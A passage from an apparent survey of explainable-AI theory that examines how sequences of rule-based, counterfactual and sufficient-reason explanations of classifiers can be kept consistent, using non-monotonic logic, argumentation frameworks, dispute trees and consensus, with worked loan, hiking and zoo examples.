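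Paulino-Passos and Toni suspect that users would mind this much less than losing an expectation, since a later explanation may just add detail. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, so this remains a hypothesis. Psychological experiments give some support to cautious monotonicity as a description of how people reason. The paper leaves open which explanation methods have the three properties and whether users would notice.

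### When the broad rule comes second

Rules are easy to compare for specificity, but Paulino-Passos and Toni want a definition that works for any kind of explanation. They say that an explanation, or a sequence of explanations, covers an input if it commits the system to some output for that input. An explanation or sequence A is more specific than another, B, if B covers every input that A covers.

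They then define a cautious way to read a growing sequence, which they call "most sceptically specific". This reading must be consistent. If a new explanation is more specific than the whole sequence before it, it overrides the sequence wherever it implies an output. Otherwise, for any input where the two imply different outputs, the user forms no expectation. Where they agree, or only one of them implies an output, the user expects that output.

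The definition is incomplete when the new explanation is more specific, because it settles only the inputs that the new explanation covers. In the first example, it doesn't determine whether the user should still expect 1 for (5, 0) after receiving the narrower rule. Presumably the user should keep that expectation, but a relation that dropped it would also satisfy the definition.

A larger problem appears if the user asks the same two questions in the opposite order. The narrow rule, "f > 10 and g > 3, so 0", comes first, explaining the output for (20, 5). The broad rule, "f > 0, so 1", comes second. It covers (5, 0), which the narrow rule does not, so it is not more specific. The two rules disagree about (20, 5), so under the definition the user has no expectation for that input. But the system has already given an output and an explanation for it, so reflexivity fails.

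Repeating the questions makes matters stranger. The table follows a user who asks about each input twice.

| Query | Output and explanation | What the sequence now implies for (20, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 5) | 0, because f > 10 and g > 3 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 1, because f > 0 | nothing |
| (20, 5) again | 0, because f > 10 and g > 3 | 0 |
| (5, 0) again | 1, because f > 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the sequence so far implies nothing about (20, 5), so the narrow rule has nothing to conflict with and its output stands. By then the sequence covers every input with f > 0. The broad rule covers exactly the same inputs, and the definition counts equal coverage as "more specific". So when the broad rule appears again in the fourth row, it takes precedence on all of these inputs, including (20, 5), where the model has given 0 both times.

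These failures come from comparing the newest explanation with everything before it. The simpler reading in the first example compares rules with each other and lets the narrower one win, regardless of which came first. It gives 0 for (20, 5) in every row. So the idea of specificity passes this test, but the general definition needs to be corrected.

Letting the latest explanation override earlier ones would be worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar legal principle that a later law prevails over an earlier one. Legislators pass a new law to change the old one, but an explainer gives its rules in whatever order the user happens to ask. If the later rule always prevailed, the user in the table would expect 1 for (20, 5) as early as the second row.

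Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, also discuss whether new or old information should take priority, in the related case of users who correct a system by giving it rules. They argue that it depends on the setting. When a developer is debugging a model, the correction should take priority. Once a company has released the model to a large audience, existing knowledge usually should. In the intermediate case, where a group of users is evaluating the model, neither automatically takes priority and the system may weaken both. Rago and Martinez also consider protecting part of the system's knowledge from any change.

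Protecting the recorded outputs would restore reflexivity. The user knows for certain that (20, 5) gets 0, so a rule of thumb should not override that. But this protects only inputs that the user has asked about. After the second row of the table, the definition would still give no expected output for (21, 5), although the narrow rule applies to it just as well as to (20, 5).

### Rules that overlap without nesting

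Specificity can choose between two rules only if every case covered by one is also covered by the other, but not vice versa. Suppose the explanation for (5, 0) is again "f > 0, so 1", but the explanation for (20, 5) is now "g > 3, so 0". Only the first rule applies to (5, 0), only the second applies to (−5, 5), and both apply to (20, 5). Neither rule is narrower than the other, so the most sceptical reading based on specificity implies nothing about (20, 5), even though the system has just explained it. Reversing the order doesn't change this.

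Logicians call this situation the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts as many conclusions as possible without contradiction, which gives two alternative sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. The credulous approach is useful for listing the options before choosing one on other grounds. It is less useful for predicting a model's output, since the model will produce only one.

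In the opening loan example, "age at most 45, so accept" and "salary at most 50K, so reject" also overlap without nesting, so specificity cannot decide between them for the 30-year-old on 40K. The sceptical reading removes the contradiction by predicting nothing for any applicant who fits both rules. If such applicants are common, the two explanations together predict less than either did alone. The same is true of "no vacation" and "no meeting" in the hiking example. Amgoud turns to argumentation for conflicts like these.

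The user can always ask about the disputed applicant directly. If the answer is "reject, because age is at most 45 and salary is at most 50K", the new rule covers the overlap exactly, and the three explanations are consistent from then on. A system could settle every overlap this way, one query at a time, but the user might still not understand the model.

### Endless exceptions

The main objection to this approach is that an explainer can always add a narrower exception. It can treat any counterexample to "f > 0, so 1" as an exception and keep the rule, so no model output could force it into a contradiction.

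Consistency can mean little. In an extreme case, an explainer could answer the first query with the rule "every input gets this output" and each later query with a rule that fits only that input, such as "f = 20 and g = 5, so 0". A one-input rule is as specific as a rule can be, so it always takes precedence for its own input. The explanations therefore never contradict each other, and the explainer never has to withdraw one.

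This explainer also has all three properties from non-monotonic logic. The explanations imply every recorded output, so reflexivity holds. When an output is the one the user expected, the new rule changes no other expectation, so cautious monotonicity and cut hold. Yet the explainer contains no information about the model beyond the recorded outputs, so it would work equally well for a lending model and for a table of coin tosses.

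Checking the explanations against the recorded outputs doesn't expose it either. Rago and Martinez keep a record of known outputs alongside a set of explanatory rules. They prove that if the record is correct and contains every instance in some dataset, then the rules agree with the model on that dataset exactly when the rules and the record together are consistent. The theorem doesn't cover instances outside the dataset. A guarantee for every possible input would require a record of the whole feature space, and someone with such a record would not need the rules to predict anything.

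A user can still catch the empty explainer by predicting each output before asking for it. If the model accepts half of all applicants and the explainer's only general rule is "accept everyone", about half the predictions will fail. Treating explanations as commitments makes this test possible because the user must decide in advance what each explanation implies. The user can then judge the explainer better by how many expectations were overridden than by whether its explanations are consistent.

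The test gets harder as explanations get narrower. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a local explanation as a region around an instance together with a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model inside that region. If the region contains only the instance itself, the explanation can never be wrong, but it tells the user nothing beyond the output. The paper studies an auditor who receives randomly drawn instances with their outputs and explanations, and is trying to estimate how often the explanations are inaccurate. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other instances from the sample that fall in its region.

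They prove that the number of instances the auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data in the smallest region. Regions can be very small when instances have many features. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. A linear explanation that applies within some distance of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or has a region that contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In twenty dimensions, that is less than one part in a billion.

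Paulino-Passos and Toni's user is better placed than this auditor because the user chooses the inputs. A user who doubts the rule "f > 10 and g > 3" can try (11, 4) or (500, 90) without waiting for such an input to turn up. But if a rule fits only (20, 5), the user has no other input to test it on.

### Committing only to what is certain

The best reply to the objection is that an explainer can be consistent by being faithful. If explanations imply only outputs the model actually gives, they cannot conflict, so no later explanation needs to override an earlier one. The same is true of sufficient reasons that hold on the whole feature space. Paulino-Passos and Toni, in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning* (2022), built explanations of this kind for the precedent-based classifier from the bicycle example.

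They illustrate it with a loan classifier that rejects by default. Its default applicant is a 30-year-old who earns £25,000, and the classifier has five other past cases.

| Age | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | £25,000 | reject (default) |
| 40 | £30,000 | accept |
| 32 | £40,000 | accept |
| 60 | £42,000 | reject |
| 20 | £100,000 | accept |
| 86 | £150,000 | accept |

A past case counts for a new applicant only if its age and income each lie between the default's and the applicant's, or equal one of them. Among the cases that count, one farther from the default in both age and income overrides a nearer one with the opposite decision. For a 70-year-old on £44,000, the rejected 60-year-old counts and overrides the accepted applicants aged 40 and 32. The accepted 86-year-old doesn't count, being older than the new applicant and so outside the range. The classifier therefore rejects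 the 70-year-old.

Specificity can restore consistency without making the explanations true. Suppose the explainer for the same classifier gives counterfactuals, which name a changed input that would get a different output. A 50-year-old on £50,000 gets a loan, and the explainer says that a 75-year-old on £43,000 would not. A user who assumes this is the smallest change that would reverse the decision will expect the classifier to accept everyone in between, including a 65-year-old on £45,000. But the classifier rejects that applicant, and the explainer says the classifier would accept a 59-year-old on £43,000.

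The second explanation covers ages from 59 to 65 and incomes from £43,000 to £45,000. This range lies inside that of the first explanation, so the second overrides the first and the two are consistent. But the 70-year-old on £44,000 falls only within the range of the first, so the user will still wrongly expect the classifier to accept this applicant.

Dispute trees avoid this error. A dispute tree lists the past cases that decided an application and shows which case overrides which. For a 90-year-old on £200,000, the tree is a single chain in which the 40-year-old overrides the default, the 60-year-old overrides the 40-year-old, and the 86-year-old overrides the 60-year-old. The last case is an acceptance, so the classifier accepts the application. The 86-year-old and the 40-year-old are on the winning side, and the 60-year-old and the default are on the losing side.

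To apply the tree to a new applicant, the user crosses out the cases that don't count for that applicant. If the remaining chain ends in a winning case, the new applicant gets the same decision. If the tree has several branches, each one has to end in a winning case. For the 50-year-old on £50,000, only the default and the 40-year-old remain. The 40-year-old is a winning case, so the tree correctly implies that the classifier will accept. For the 70-year-old on £44,000, the chain ends with the 60-year-old, a losing case, so the tree implies nothing.

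Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that the classifier will output whatever a sequence of these trees implies. The sequence is always consistent, and adding a tree never cancels anything the earlier ones implied. An explainer cannot exploit endless exceptions here, because no tree requires an exception.

A drawback is that the trees often imply nothing. Suppose two applicants, aged 19 and 21, each earn £110,000. Of the cases in the tree for the 90-year-old, only the default counts for either applicant, and it is a losing case, so the tree implies no prediction for either. The classifier accepts the 19-year-old because of the accepted 20-year-old on £100,000, and rejects the 21-year-old, for whom that case doesn't count. The tree contains nothing that distinguishes the two applicants, and the same prediction for both would have been wrong about one of them.

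The proof also depends on knowing how the classifier works. The user can reuse a tree safely because it contains the cases that the classifier compares, and a black box provides no such list. Paulino-Passos and Toni did not measure how often people could reuse a tree in a real application. Paulino Passos's doctoral thesis, *Non-monotonicity in case-based reasoning and explanations with applications to legal reasoning*, also uses dispute trees to illustrate the model of explanations as commitments.

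The reply therefore answers the objection by giving up the feature that prompted it. Reasoning with dispute trees is monotonic because the trees never commit the system to anything uncertain, so none has to be overridden. Paulino-Passos and Toni suggest a compromise, in which a tree that ends in a losing case would still count as a provisional explanation until a later one overrode it. The user would then have an expectation about the 19-year-old and the 21-year-old, but it might be wrong for one of them.

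## Choosing among conflicting explanations with argumentation

An explainer that has only a sample of a black box's outputs cannot build dispute trees, but it can still avoid contradictions by choosing which of its conflicting reasons to give. Argumentation theory offers several ways to choose, but each leaves some instances without an explanation or allows some contradictions.

### What no selection can guarantee

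Coherence rules out overlapping reasons for different classes. Success means that every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation. Irreducibility means that dropping any value from a reason would make it fail on the sample. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier proved that no explainer working from a sample can guarantee all three properties, and Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui give a proof that needs only three instances.

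| Instance | f₁ | f₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An explanation of A can use only A's values. The value f₁ = 0 is not a sufficient reason, because C also has it and belongs to another class. The value f₂ = 1 is sufficient, since only A has it. The two values together are also sufficient, but irreducibility excludes the pair because f₁ = 0 adds nothing. Success requires that A have an explanation, so it must be f₂ = 1. By the same reasoning, the explanation of B must be f₁ = 1. But an instance with the values (1, 1) would fit both reasons, and A and B belong to different classes, so coherence fails.

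The proof needs C because without it, the explainer could explain A by f₁ = 0 and B by f₁ = 1, and no instance fits both. With a third feature, though, two classes are enough to produce the same conflict, as in a sample where (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) belong to class 0 while (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) belong to class 1. The only irreducible reason for (0, 1, 0) is f₂ = 1, the only one for (1, 0, 1) is f₁ = 1, and (1, 1, 0) fits both.

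The proof also assumes that explanations hold on the sample, but this follows from the other assumptions. Suppose an explanation for one instance also fitted a sampled instance y of another class. By success, y has its own explanation, which also fits y, so the two explanations would conflict.

An explainer can have any two of the three properties of success, irreducibility and coherence. If it gives every irreducible reason, it has success but its reasons conflict. If it omits reasons until none conflict, it has coherence but may leave some instances unexplained. It can keep both success and coherence by giving longer reasons, in the extreme case the whole instance.

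That last resort works for tables, where every instance has a value for every feature, but it can fail for text and molecules. Suppose a model classifies the one-word review "great" as positive and the review "not great" as negative, and an explanation has to be a phrase from the review. The only possible explanation of the first review is "great", which also occurs in the second. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove that an explainer can give every instance a sufficient explanation only if no instance is part of another with a different class. Nine of the ten datasets they examined, of molecules, proteins, peptides and text sentiment, break this condition. In one set of molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14 per cent are contained in a molecule with the opposite label. With such data, no explainer can achieve both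 success and coherence, however long its explanations are.

### Arguments, attacks and extensions

Argumentation is a form of non-monotonic reasoning in which a conclusion stands only as long as an argument for it survives the arguments against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential version that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The reasoner first lists the arguments and notes which ones attack which others, then decides which to accept by looking only at the pattern of attacks.

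For example, a vase looks red, which is an argument that it is red. Someone then notices a red lamp above it. This attacks the argument, because almost anything pale would look red under such a lamp. The conclusion that the vase is red is no longer justified, although the vase looks the same as before. If the lamp turns out to be switched off, the attack fails and the conclusion is justified again.

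To apply this to explanations, Amgoud treats each irreducible reason as an argument ⟨L, c⟩, where L is the set of feature values in the reason and c is the class it supports. The argument ⟨L, c⟩ attacks ⟨L′, c′⟩ if c and c′ differ and some possible instance fits both L and L′, which is the same condition as a violation of coherence.

These attacks are always mutual. For example, "no vacation, so no hike" and "no meeting, so hike" attack each other equally, whereas the lamp and the vase involve a one-way attack, in which the lamp gives a reason to doubt the colour of the vase. The pattern of mutual attacks shows only which reasons an explainer could give together, and gives no grounds for preferring either explanation.

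A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of them attacks another. A naive extension is a conflict-free set to which no other argument can be added without creating a conflict. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Amgoud's 2021 talk uses naive extensions and the 2023 paper with Muller and Trenquier uses stable ones, but here they are the same sets. Any argument outside a naive extension conflicts with some member, and that member attacks it because attacks are mutual, so the extension is stable. Conversely, a stable extension attacks every argument outside it, so none can be added without conflict, and the extension is naive.

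### Four ways to explain who hikes

The sample of seven people and a hike supports five irreducible reasons. "No vacation" and "no meeting" attack each other, and so do "vacation" and "meeting". The reason "concert and no exhibition, so no hike" conflicts with both reasons for hiking. These conflicts give four extensions.

| Extension | Reasons in it | People it explains |
|---|---|---|
| No-hike set | No vacation, so no hike; meeting, so no hike; concert and no exhibition, so no hike | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
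| Hike set | Vacation, so hike; no meeting, so hike | 2, 4, 7 |
| Vacation set | Vacation, so hike; no vacation, so no hike | All seven |
| Meeting set | No meeting, so hike; meeting, so no hike | All seven |

The function that Amgoud proposed in 2021 accepts only reasons that belong to every extension. No reason belongs to all four extensions, so none of the seven people gets an explanation.

This function keeps exactly the reasons that nothing attacks. An unattacked reason can join any conflict-free set, so every extension contains it. If something attacks a reason, at least one extension contains the attacker and excludes the reason. The function therefore deletes both sides of every conflict. Logicians who reason from inconsistent information use a similar test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the statements that pass it "innocent bystanders". In the proof's three-row table, the function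 would explain C but not A or B. In the experiment on five datasets described earlier, it would delete most reasons unless the sample was nearly complete.

### Selecting the best extensions

The more extensions there are, the less they tend to have in common. Konieczny, Marquis and Vesic (2015), in *On Supported Inference and Extension Selection in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, suggested discarding the weaker extensions and then accepting what the rest share. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier built a family of explainers on the same idea, each combining a rule for selecting extensions with a rule for accepting reasons from them.

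The selection rule can keep all the extensions, or only those that contain the most arguments, cover the most instances or cover the most classes. It can also select by the number of instances covered and break ties by the number of classes covered. The acceptance rule can then require a reason to be in all the selected extensions or in at least one. These options correspond to sceptical reasoning, described earlier, and credulous reasoning, respectively.

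With the stricter acceptance rule, the hiking sample gives these results.

| Selection rule | Extensions selected | Reasons they all share | People explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | All four | None | 0 of 7 |
| Most arguments | No-hike set | All three reasons for not hiking | 4 of 7 |
| Most instances covered | Vacation set, meeting set | None | 0 of 7 |
| Most classes covered | Vacation set, meeting set | None | 0 of 7 |

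The vacation set and the meeting set each explain everyone, but they tie and have no reason in common, so selecting both leaves everyone without an explanation. Selecting by number of arguments works better because it picks out only one set.

Amgoud and colleagues give a larger example with seven instances and three classes, which produce eight arguments and nine extensions. Choosing the extensions that cover the most instances leaves three, with six instances each, but they share only one reason, which fits two instances. Choosing the extensions with the most arguments also leaves three, but these share three reasons, which together fit five instances. In this example, the first rule explains fewer instances than the second, although it was designed to cover as many as possible.

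Amgoud and colleagues also prove which combinations guarantee which property when there is more than one extension.

| Selection rule | Accept reasons in all selected extensions | Accept reasons in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | Coherence | Success |
| Any other | Coherence | Neither |

Requiring a reason to be in all the selected extensions guarantees coherence because the accepted reasons then all belong to one conflict-free set. Accepting reasons from any selected extension guarantees success only if the explainer keeps all the extensions. Every reason belongs to at least one extension, so the explainer then accepts every reason, including all those that conflict. If it discards some extensions and accepts every reason in the rest, it may lose the only reason for some instance and still accept reasons that conflict. Amgoud and colleagues therefore advise against such combinations.

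Konieczny and colleagues describe an intermediate acceptance rule that could be useful here. It scores each argument by the number of extensions it appears in, then builds a set by adding arguments from highest score to lowest, skipping any that would create a conflict. Different ways of breaking ties can produce different sets, and the rule accepts only the arguments that appear in all of them. In one of their examples, it accepts an argument that belongs to seven of eight extensions, which the strict rule rejects. The accepted arguments never conflict, so an explainer using this rule would be coherent. But it would not help with the hiking sample, because "vacation", "no vacation", "meeting" and "no meeting" are tied, each appearing in two extensions.

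### Results on five datasets

Amgoud and colleagues tested four of the coherent explainers on the five datasets they had used to measure conflict. The table gives the percentage of instances that received at least one explanation.

| Selection rule | Income | Diabetes | Loans | Titanic survival | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all (the 2021 function) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most classes covered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
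| Most arguments | 40 | 60 | 48 | 43 | 48 |
| Most instances covered | 14 | 36 | 42 | 81 | 96 |

The 2021 function explained nothing on any dataset. Selecting extensions by the number of classes they cover did no better, which Amgoud and colleagues attribute to the datasets having only two classes. With two classes, an extension gets the top score if it contains one reason for each, so this rule discards only extensions that explain a single class. The rule may be more useful for a classifier with many classes.

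Selecting extensions by their number of arguments gave explanations for between 40 and 60 per cent of instances. When extensions were selected by the number of instances they covered, the share explained varied much more, from 14 per cent on the income data to 96 per cent on reoffending, and was lower than under the first rule on three of the five datasets. Ties like the one between the vacation set and the meeting set are a likely cause, although the paper doesn't report how many extensions each rule selected.

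An explainer could break ties by picking one of the winning extensions at random. It would stay coherent, since a single extension contains no conflicts, and it would explain at least as many instances as before. With the vacation set alone, all seven people in the hiking sample get a short explanation, and none of these explanations contradict each other. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which only rules out guaranteeing all three properties for every sample, and this sample happens to permit them. But an explainer that picked the meeting set instead would give different reasons for the same seven outputs.

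### People who get no explanation

Amgoud and colleagues recommend selecting by instances covered, with classes as the tie-breaker, for fields such as banking and healthcare, where the people affected often ask for explanations. On the loans data, selecting by instances covered left 58 per cent of instances unexplained, so a bank using it would have no explanation to give more than half of its applicants. Adding the tie-breaker would probably change little there, for the same reason that selecting by classes failed.

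The people left without an explanation may also share the same outcome. In the hiking sample, selecting the extension with the most arguments explains the decisions of everyone who stays at home and nobody who hikes, because that extension contains only reasons for not hiking. If a bank's largest extension contained only reasons for acceptance, the rejected applicants, who most need an explanation, would not get one.

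Adding a person to the sample can also remove other people's explanations. Amgoud's eighth person, who hikes despite having a concert and no exhibition, refutes the third reason in the no-hike set. The four remaining reasons form four extensions of two reasons each. All four extensions now tie for the most arguments and have no reason in common, so persons 1, 3, 5 and 6 lose their explanations. Yet nothing in the larger sample contradicts "no vacation, so no hike" or "meeting, so no hike", and each of the four people fits at least one of them.

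Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui conclude that irreducibility is the property to give up, which means accepting explanations with unnecessary details. Success is worth keeping because some laws give people a right to an explanation, and coherence is worth keeping because people need explanations that are not false.

Saying nothing is still defensible. Suppose person 1, who has a meeting and no vacation, wants to know how to get the other prediction. "No vacation, so no hike" implies that cancelling the meeting would not be enough, and "meeting, so no hike" implies that taking a vacation would not be enough. If only one of these reasons is true, the false one could discourage person 1 from a change that would have worked. An explainer that says nothing avoids this mistake. It would be more helpful to give both reasons and add that the sample is not enough to determine which one holds, though this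 would take more effort to understand.

### Whether coverage is evidence of truth

Coherent reasons can still be false, like the two about the staircase light. In Amgoud and colleagues' example with three classes, selecting by number of arguments accepts the reason "f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0, so class c₀", which is based on a single instance. Elsewhere in the paper, they suppose that the model assigns another instance with these two values to class c₁, which would make the accepted reason false.

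The number of arguments in an extension is especially poor evidence. In the hiking sample, the no-hike set is chosen only because it contains a third reason, which the eighth person refutes. When a sample has few instances of some kind, it can support many narrow reasons about them because there is little to rule those reasons out. Each of these reasons adds to the count.

Coverage is a better basis for choosing between conflicting reasons, since a reason that has fitted many instances without an exception is more credible than one that has fitted a single instance. If a reason fits 300 randomly chosen instances and all of them have the predicted class, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the instances it fits are exceptions. But this holds only for a reason chosen in advance. An explainer that searches thousands of combinations and keeps those without exceptions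 will keep some that have none only by luck.

The selection rule also measures the coverage of the whole extension, from which we can infer little about any one reason. A hundred reasons that fit three applicants each can cover as many people as one reason that fits 300. Coverage also can't decide between the vacation set and the meeting set, because both explain everyone in the sample and differ only about people outside it.

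Coverage can be more useful for predicting an output than for explaining one. Suppose someone asks about the eighth person before the model's output is known. The no-hike set implies that this person will stay at home. The vacation set and the meeting set, which have the best coverage, both correctly imply a hike, because the person has a vacation and no meeting. Logicians call this a floating conclusion, which all the candidate sets support but by different arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites John Horty's view that such conclusions are acceptable when they are valuable compared with the harm of being wrong. Floating conclusions don't help someone who wants an explanation, because that person already has the output and is asking which argument for it is right.

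Truth matters less in some uses of argumentation. *Clash of the Explainers* (2023) uses argumentation to choose among several explanation methods for the same model. It takes the view that there may be many suitable ways to explain a decision and that the best one depends on the context. This is reasonable if the methods answer different questions, as when two feature-weight methods measure different quantities. But conflicting sufficient reasons cannot all be true, because they answer the same question.

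Amgoud and colleagues built the entire feature space for each dataset, so they could have tested how often the accepted reasons were true by checking each one against the instances outside the sample. They report how many instances each explainer covered, but not how many of its reasons would pass this check. They suggest weighting each argument by the importance of its features to bring the reasons closer to those that hold on the whole feature space. One argument could then be stronger than another, and the attacks would no longer have to be equal. The quality of the explanations would depend on the weights, which would have to come from somewhere other than the attacks.

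## Longer explanations that cannot conflict

The argumentation explainers avoid contradictions by leaving some instances unexplained. An explainer can instead explain every instance, with explanations long enough that they never overlap. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui favour this option and worked out which explainers do this.

Sufficient reasons that hold on the whole feature space would be ideal, since every instance has one and they never conflict, but they cannot yet be computed for large neural networks. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) dates the first experiments computing them for neural networks to 2019 and sees no observable improvement since. Researchers have therefore turned to reasons that hold only within some distance of the instance, or only on a sample.

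A sample-based explainer has both success and coherence if it draws its explanations from what Amgoud and colleagues call an envelope. An envelope is a set of reasons that all hold on the sample. Every sampled instance fits at least one of them, and no possible instance fits two reasons for different classes. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no other explainers have both properties, provided that each explanation uses only values from the instance it explains. They also describe three ways to pick an envelope, since a sample can have many.

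### The trivial, irrefutable and surrogate explainers

The trivial explainer gives the whole instance as the explanation. In the hiking example, it would explain that person 1 will not hike because they have no vacation, no concert, a meeting and no exhibition. Only one possible instance fits this explanation, so it can't conflict with another explanation of this kind, and new data can't refute it. But it only repeats the input, and Amgoud and colleagues consider it useless to users.

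The irrefutable explainer gives every reason that holds on the sample and conflicts with no other such reason. Amgoud's 2021 function is similar, but it considers only irreducible reasons, and it gave no explanations in the experiments on five datasets. The irrefutable explainer also considers longer reasons, up to the whole instance. Any reason for another class that conflicted with the whole instance would have to fit that instance, and so would not hold on the sample. Every instance therefore gets at least one explanation.

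In the hiking sample of seven people, "no vacation, so no hike" conflicts with "no meeting, so hike". Adding a condition gives "no vacation and a meeting, so no hike", which conflicts with no other explanation and applies to all four people who stay at home. The hikers' explanations need three conditions. "Vacation and no meeting, so hike" still conflicts with "concert and no exhibition, so no hike", so they have to add either "no concert" or "exhibition". Once the eighth person refutes the explanation about the concert, two conditions are enough for the hikers as well.

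To test whether a reason E is irrefutable, the explainer takes, from each sampled instance of another class, all the values that do not contradict E and checks whether they form a reason that holds on the sample. If they do, that reason conflicts with E. If they don't, no smaller selection of those values can hold either, so one check per instance is enough. With n features and m instances, the test takes at most on the order of n²m² steps. To find a short explanation, the explainer starts with the whole instance and drops one value at a time, as long as the remaining values are irrefutable.

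The surrogate explainer fits a simpler classifier to the sample and explains that classifier instead. Unlike LIME, which fits a new surrogate for each instance, it uses one surrogate for all instances. This surrogate must give the same output as the model on every instance in the sample. A decision tree can always do this, if necessary by giving each instance its own branch. To explain an instance, the explainer follows its branch and removes any condition that makes no difference to the tree's output. It can check this quickly for the whole feature space using the tree's structure. The resulting explanations are sufficient reasons for the tree on every possible instance, so they cannot conflict.

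A tree that splits only on vacations classifies everyone in the hiking sample correctly, and so does a tree that splits only on meetings. These trees produce the vacation set and the meeting set, which tied under argumentation. A tree-building algorithm will pick one of the trees, but only because it has a rule for breaking ties.

### The antelope and the crow

Amgoud and colleagues compare the explainers on a dataset that describes 101 zoo animals by sixteen features and sorts them into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and fish. They assume that the model classifies all the animals correctly. Every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal, so "gives milk" is an irreducible reason for classifying the antelope as a mammal. Every animal with feathers is a bird, so "has feathers" is an irreducible reason for classifying the crow as a bird. The two reasons conflict for any animal that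 has both features, though no animal in the data does.

The irrefutable explanation found for the antelope has fourteen conditions. The antelope is a mammal because it has hair, teeth, a backbone, a tail and four legs, gives milk, breathes air and is at least the size of a cat, and because it has no feathers, lays no eggs, does not fly, does not live in water, is not a predator and is not venomous. Dropping any one of these conditions would create a conflict with some other reason. The explanation leaves out only whether the animal has fins and whether it is domestic, so it fits just four possible combinations of features, while the single condition "gives milk" fits half of all combinations.

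The surrogate explainer was a decision tree built with ID3, a standard algorithm that at each step splits on the feature that best separates the classes. The first split was on whether the animal gives milk. The resulting explanations are short and cannot conflict. The one for the antelope is "gives milk", and the one for the crow is "gives no milk and has feathers".

A tree that tests for feathers first would fit the data equally well. It would classify every feathered animal as "bird" without further tests, then test the others for milk. The table compares the two trees.

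| Animal | Tree that asks about milk first | Tree that asks about feathers first |
|---|---|---|
| Antelope | Mammal, because it gives milk | Mammal, because it has no feathers and gives milk |
| Crow | Bird, because it gives no milk and has feathers | Bird, because it has feathers |
| Unseen animal with milk and feathers | Mammal | Bird |

Nothing in the data favours either answer for the unseen animal. ID3 splits on milk first because that feature best separates the animals in this zoo, and a zoo with fewer mammals and more birds could have produced the other tree. Neither zoo would show what the model does with an animal that has both milk and feathers. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of surrogate is essentially arbitrary. If someone knew that no animal could have both features, the original short reasons would not conflict and no choice would be needed.

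### Coherent explanations that are false

Amgoud and colleagues also prove that every envelope corresponds to some surrogate. We can define a classifier from an envelope by assigning each instance the class of any explanation it fits. Coherence ensures that no instance gets two classes, and instances that fit no explanation can get any class. This classifier agrees with the model on the sample, and every explanation in the envelope is a sufficient reason for it on the whole feature space. So the explanations in an envelope can all be true of one classifier that matches the sample, but that classifier may not be the model.

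Their smallest example has the same pattern as the staircase light. The reasons "off because the top switch is down" and "on because the top switch is up" are both false, but they are irrefutable because they conflict with nothing else the two observations support. A surrogate tree would give the same two reasons, because only the top switch varies in the sample. Only the trivial explanations, which also include the bottom switch, are true.

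The name "irrefutable" is therefore misleading, since a single new observation can refute such an explanation. The explainer may even withdraw an explanation that no observation contradicts. Suppose a model predicts whether a shop is open, and the sample contains a winter weekend, when it is closed, and a winter weekday, when it is open. The irrefutable explanations include "weekend, so closed" and "weekday, so open". We then add a summer weekday, when the shop is open. This contradicts neither explanation, but the sample now also supports "summer, so open", which conflicts with "weekend, so closed" for a summer weekend. The explainer therefore has to replace "weekend, so closed" with "winter weekend, so closed".

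This example, adapted from one of their proofs, also violates cautious monotonicity. Before the new observation, the explanations implied that the shop would be closed on summer weekends. Seeing a prediction come true then made the user lose that expectation.

The surrogate explainer can also lose explanations, because a larger sample may lead to a different surrogate. In another of the paper's proofs, instances have two features and the model's output depends only on the second. The surrogate for a sample of two instances supports the true explanation "second feature is 1, so class 1". Adding a third instance, with a second feature of 0 and class 0, changes the surrogate. The third instance fits the explanation, but the new surrogate assigns an unseen instance with a second feature of 1 to class 0, so the explainer drops the explanation.

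### Explanations by consensus

Of these three explainers, only the trivial one never has to withdraw an explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) looked for shorter explanations with the same guarantee. They start from the trivial explanations, which are always true, and shorten them using consensus, an operation from propositional logic.

For a yes-or-no feature, consensus takes two sufficient reasons for the same class, one that requires "yes" and one that requires "no". It removes that feature from both and joins the remaining conditions into a new reason. Any instance that fits the new reason has either "yes" or "no" for the removed feature, so it also fits one of the original reasons. The new reason is therefore true if both original reasons were. The remaining conditions must not contradict each other, or no instance would fit the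 new reason.

In the hiking sample, persons 1 and 3 both stay at home and differ only in whether they have an exhibition. Consensus removes the exhibition from their full descriptions, leaving "no vacation, no concert and a meeting, so no hike". Persons 5 and 6 also differ only in the exhibition, so consensus gives "no vacation, a concert and a meeting, so no hike". These two reasons differ only in the concert, so applying consensus again gives "no vacation and a meeting, so no hike".

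The irrefutable explainer gave the same explanation, but consensus also proves that it is true on the whole feature space. The explanation fits four possible people, all of them in the sample. With the eighth person added, "vacation and no meeting, so hike" follows in the same way. Together, the two explanations cover all eight people in the sample and imply nothing about the eight possible people missing from it.

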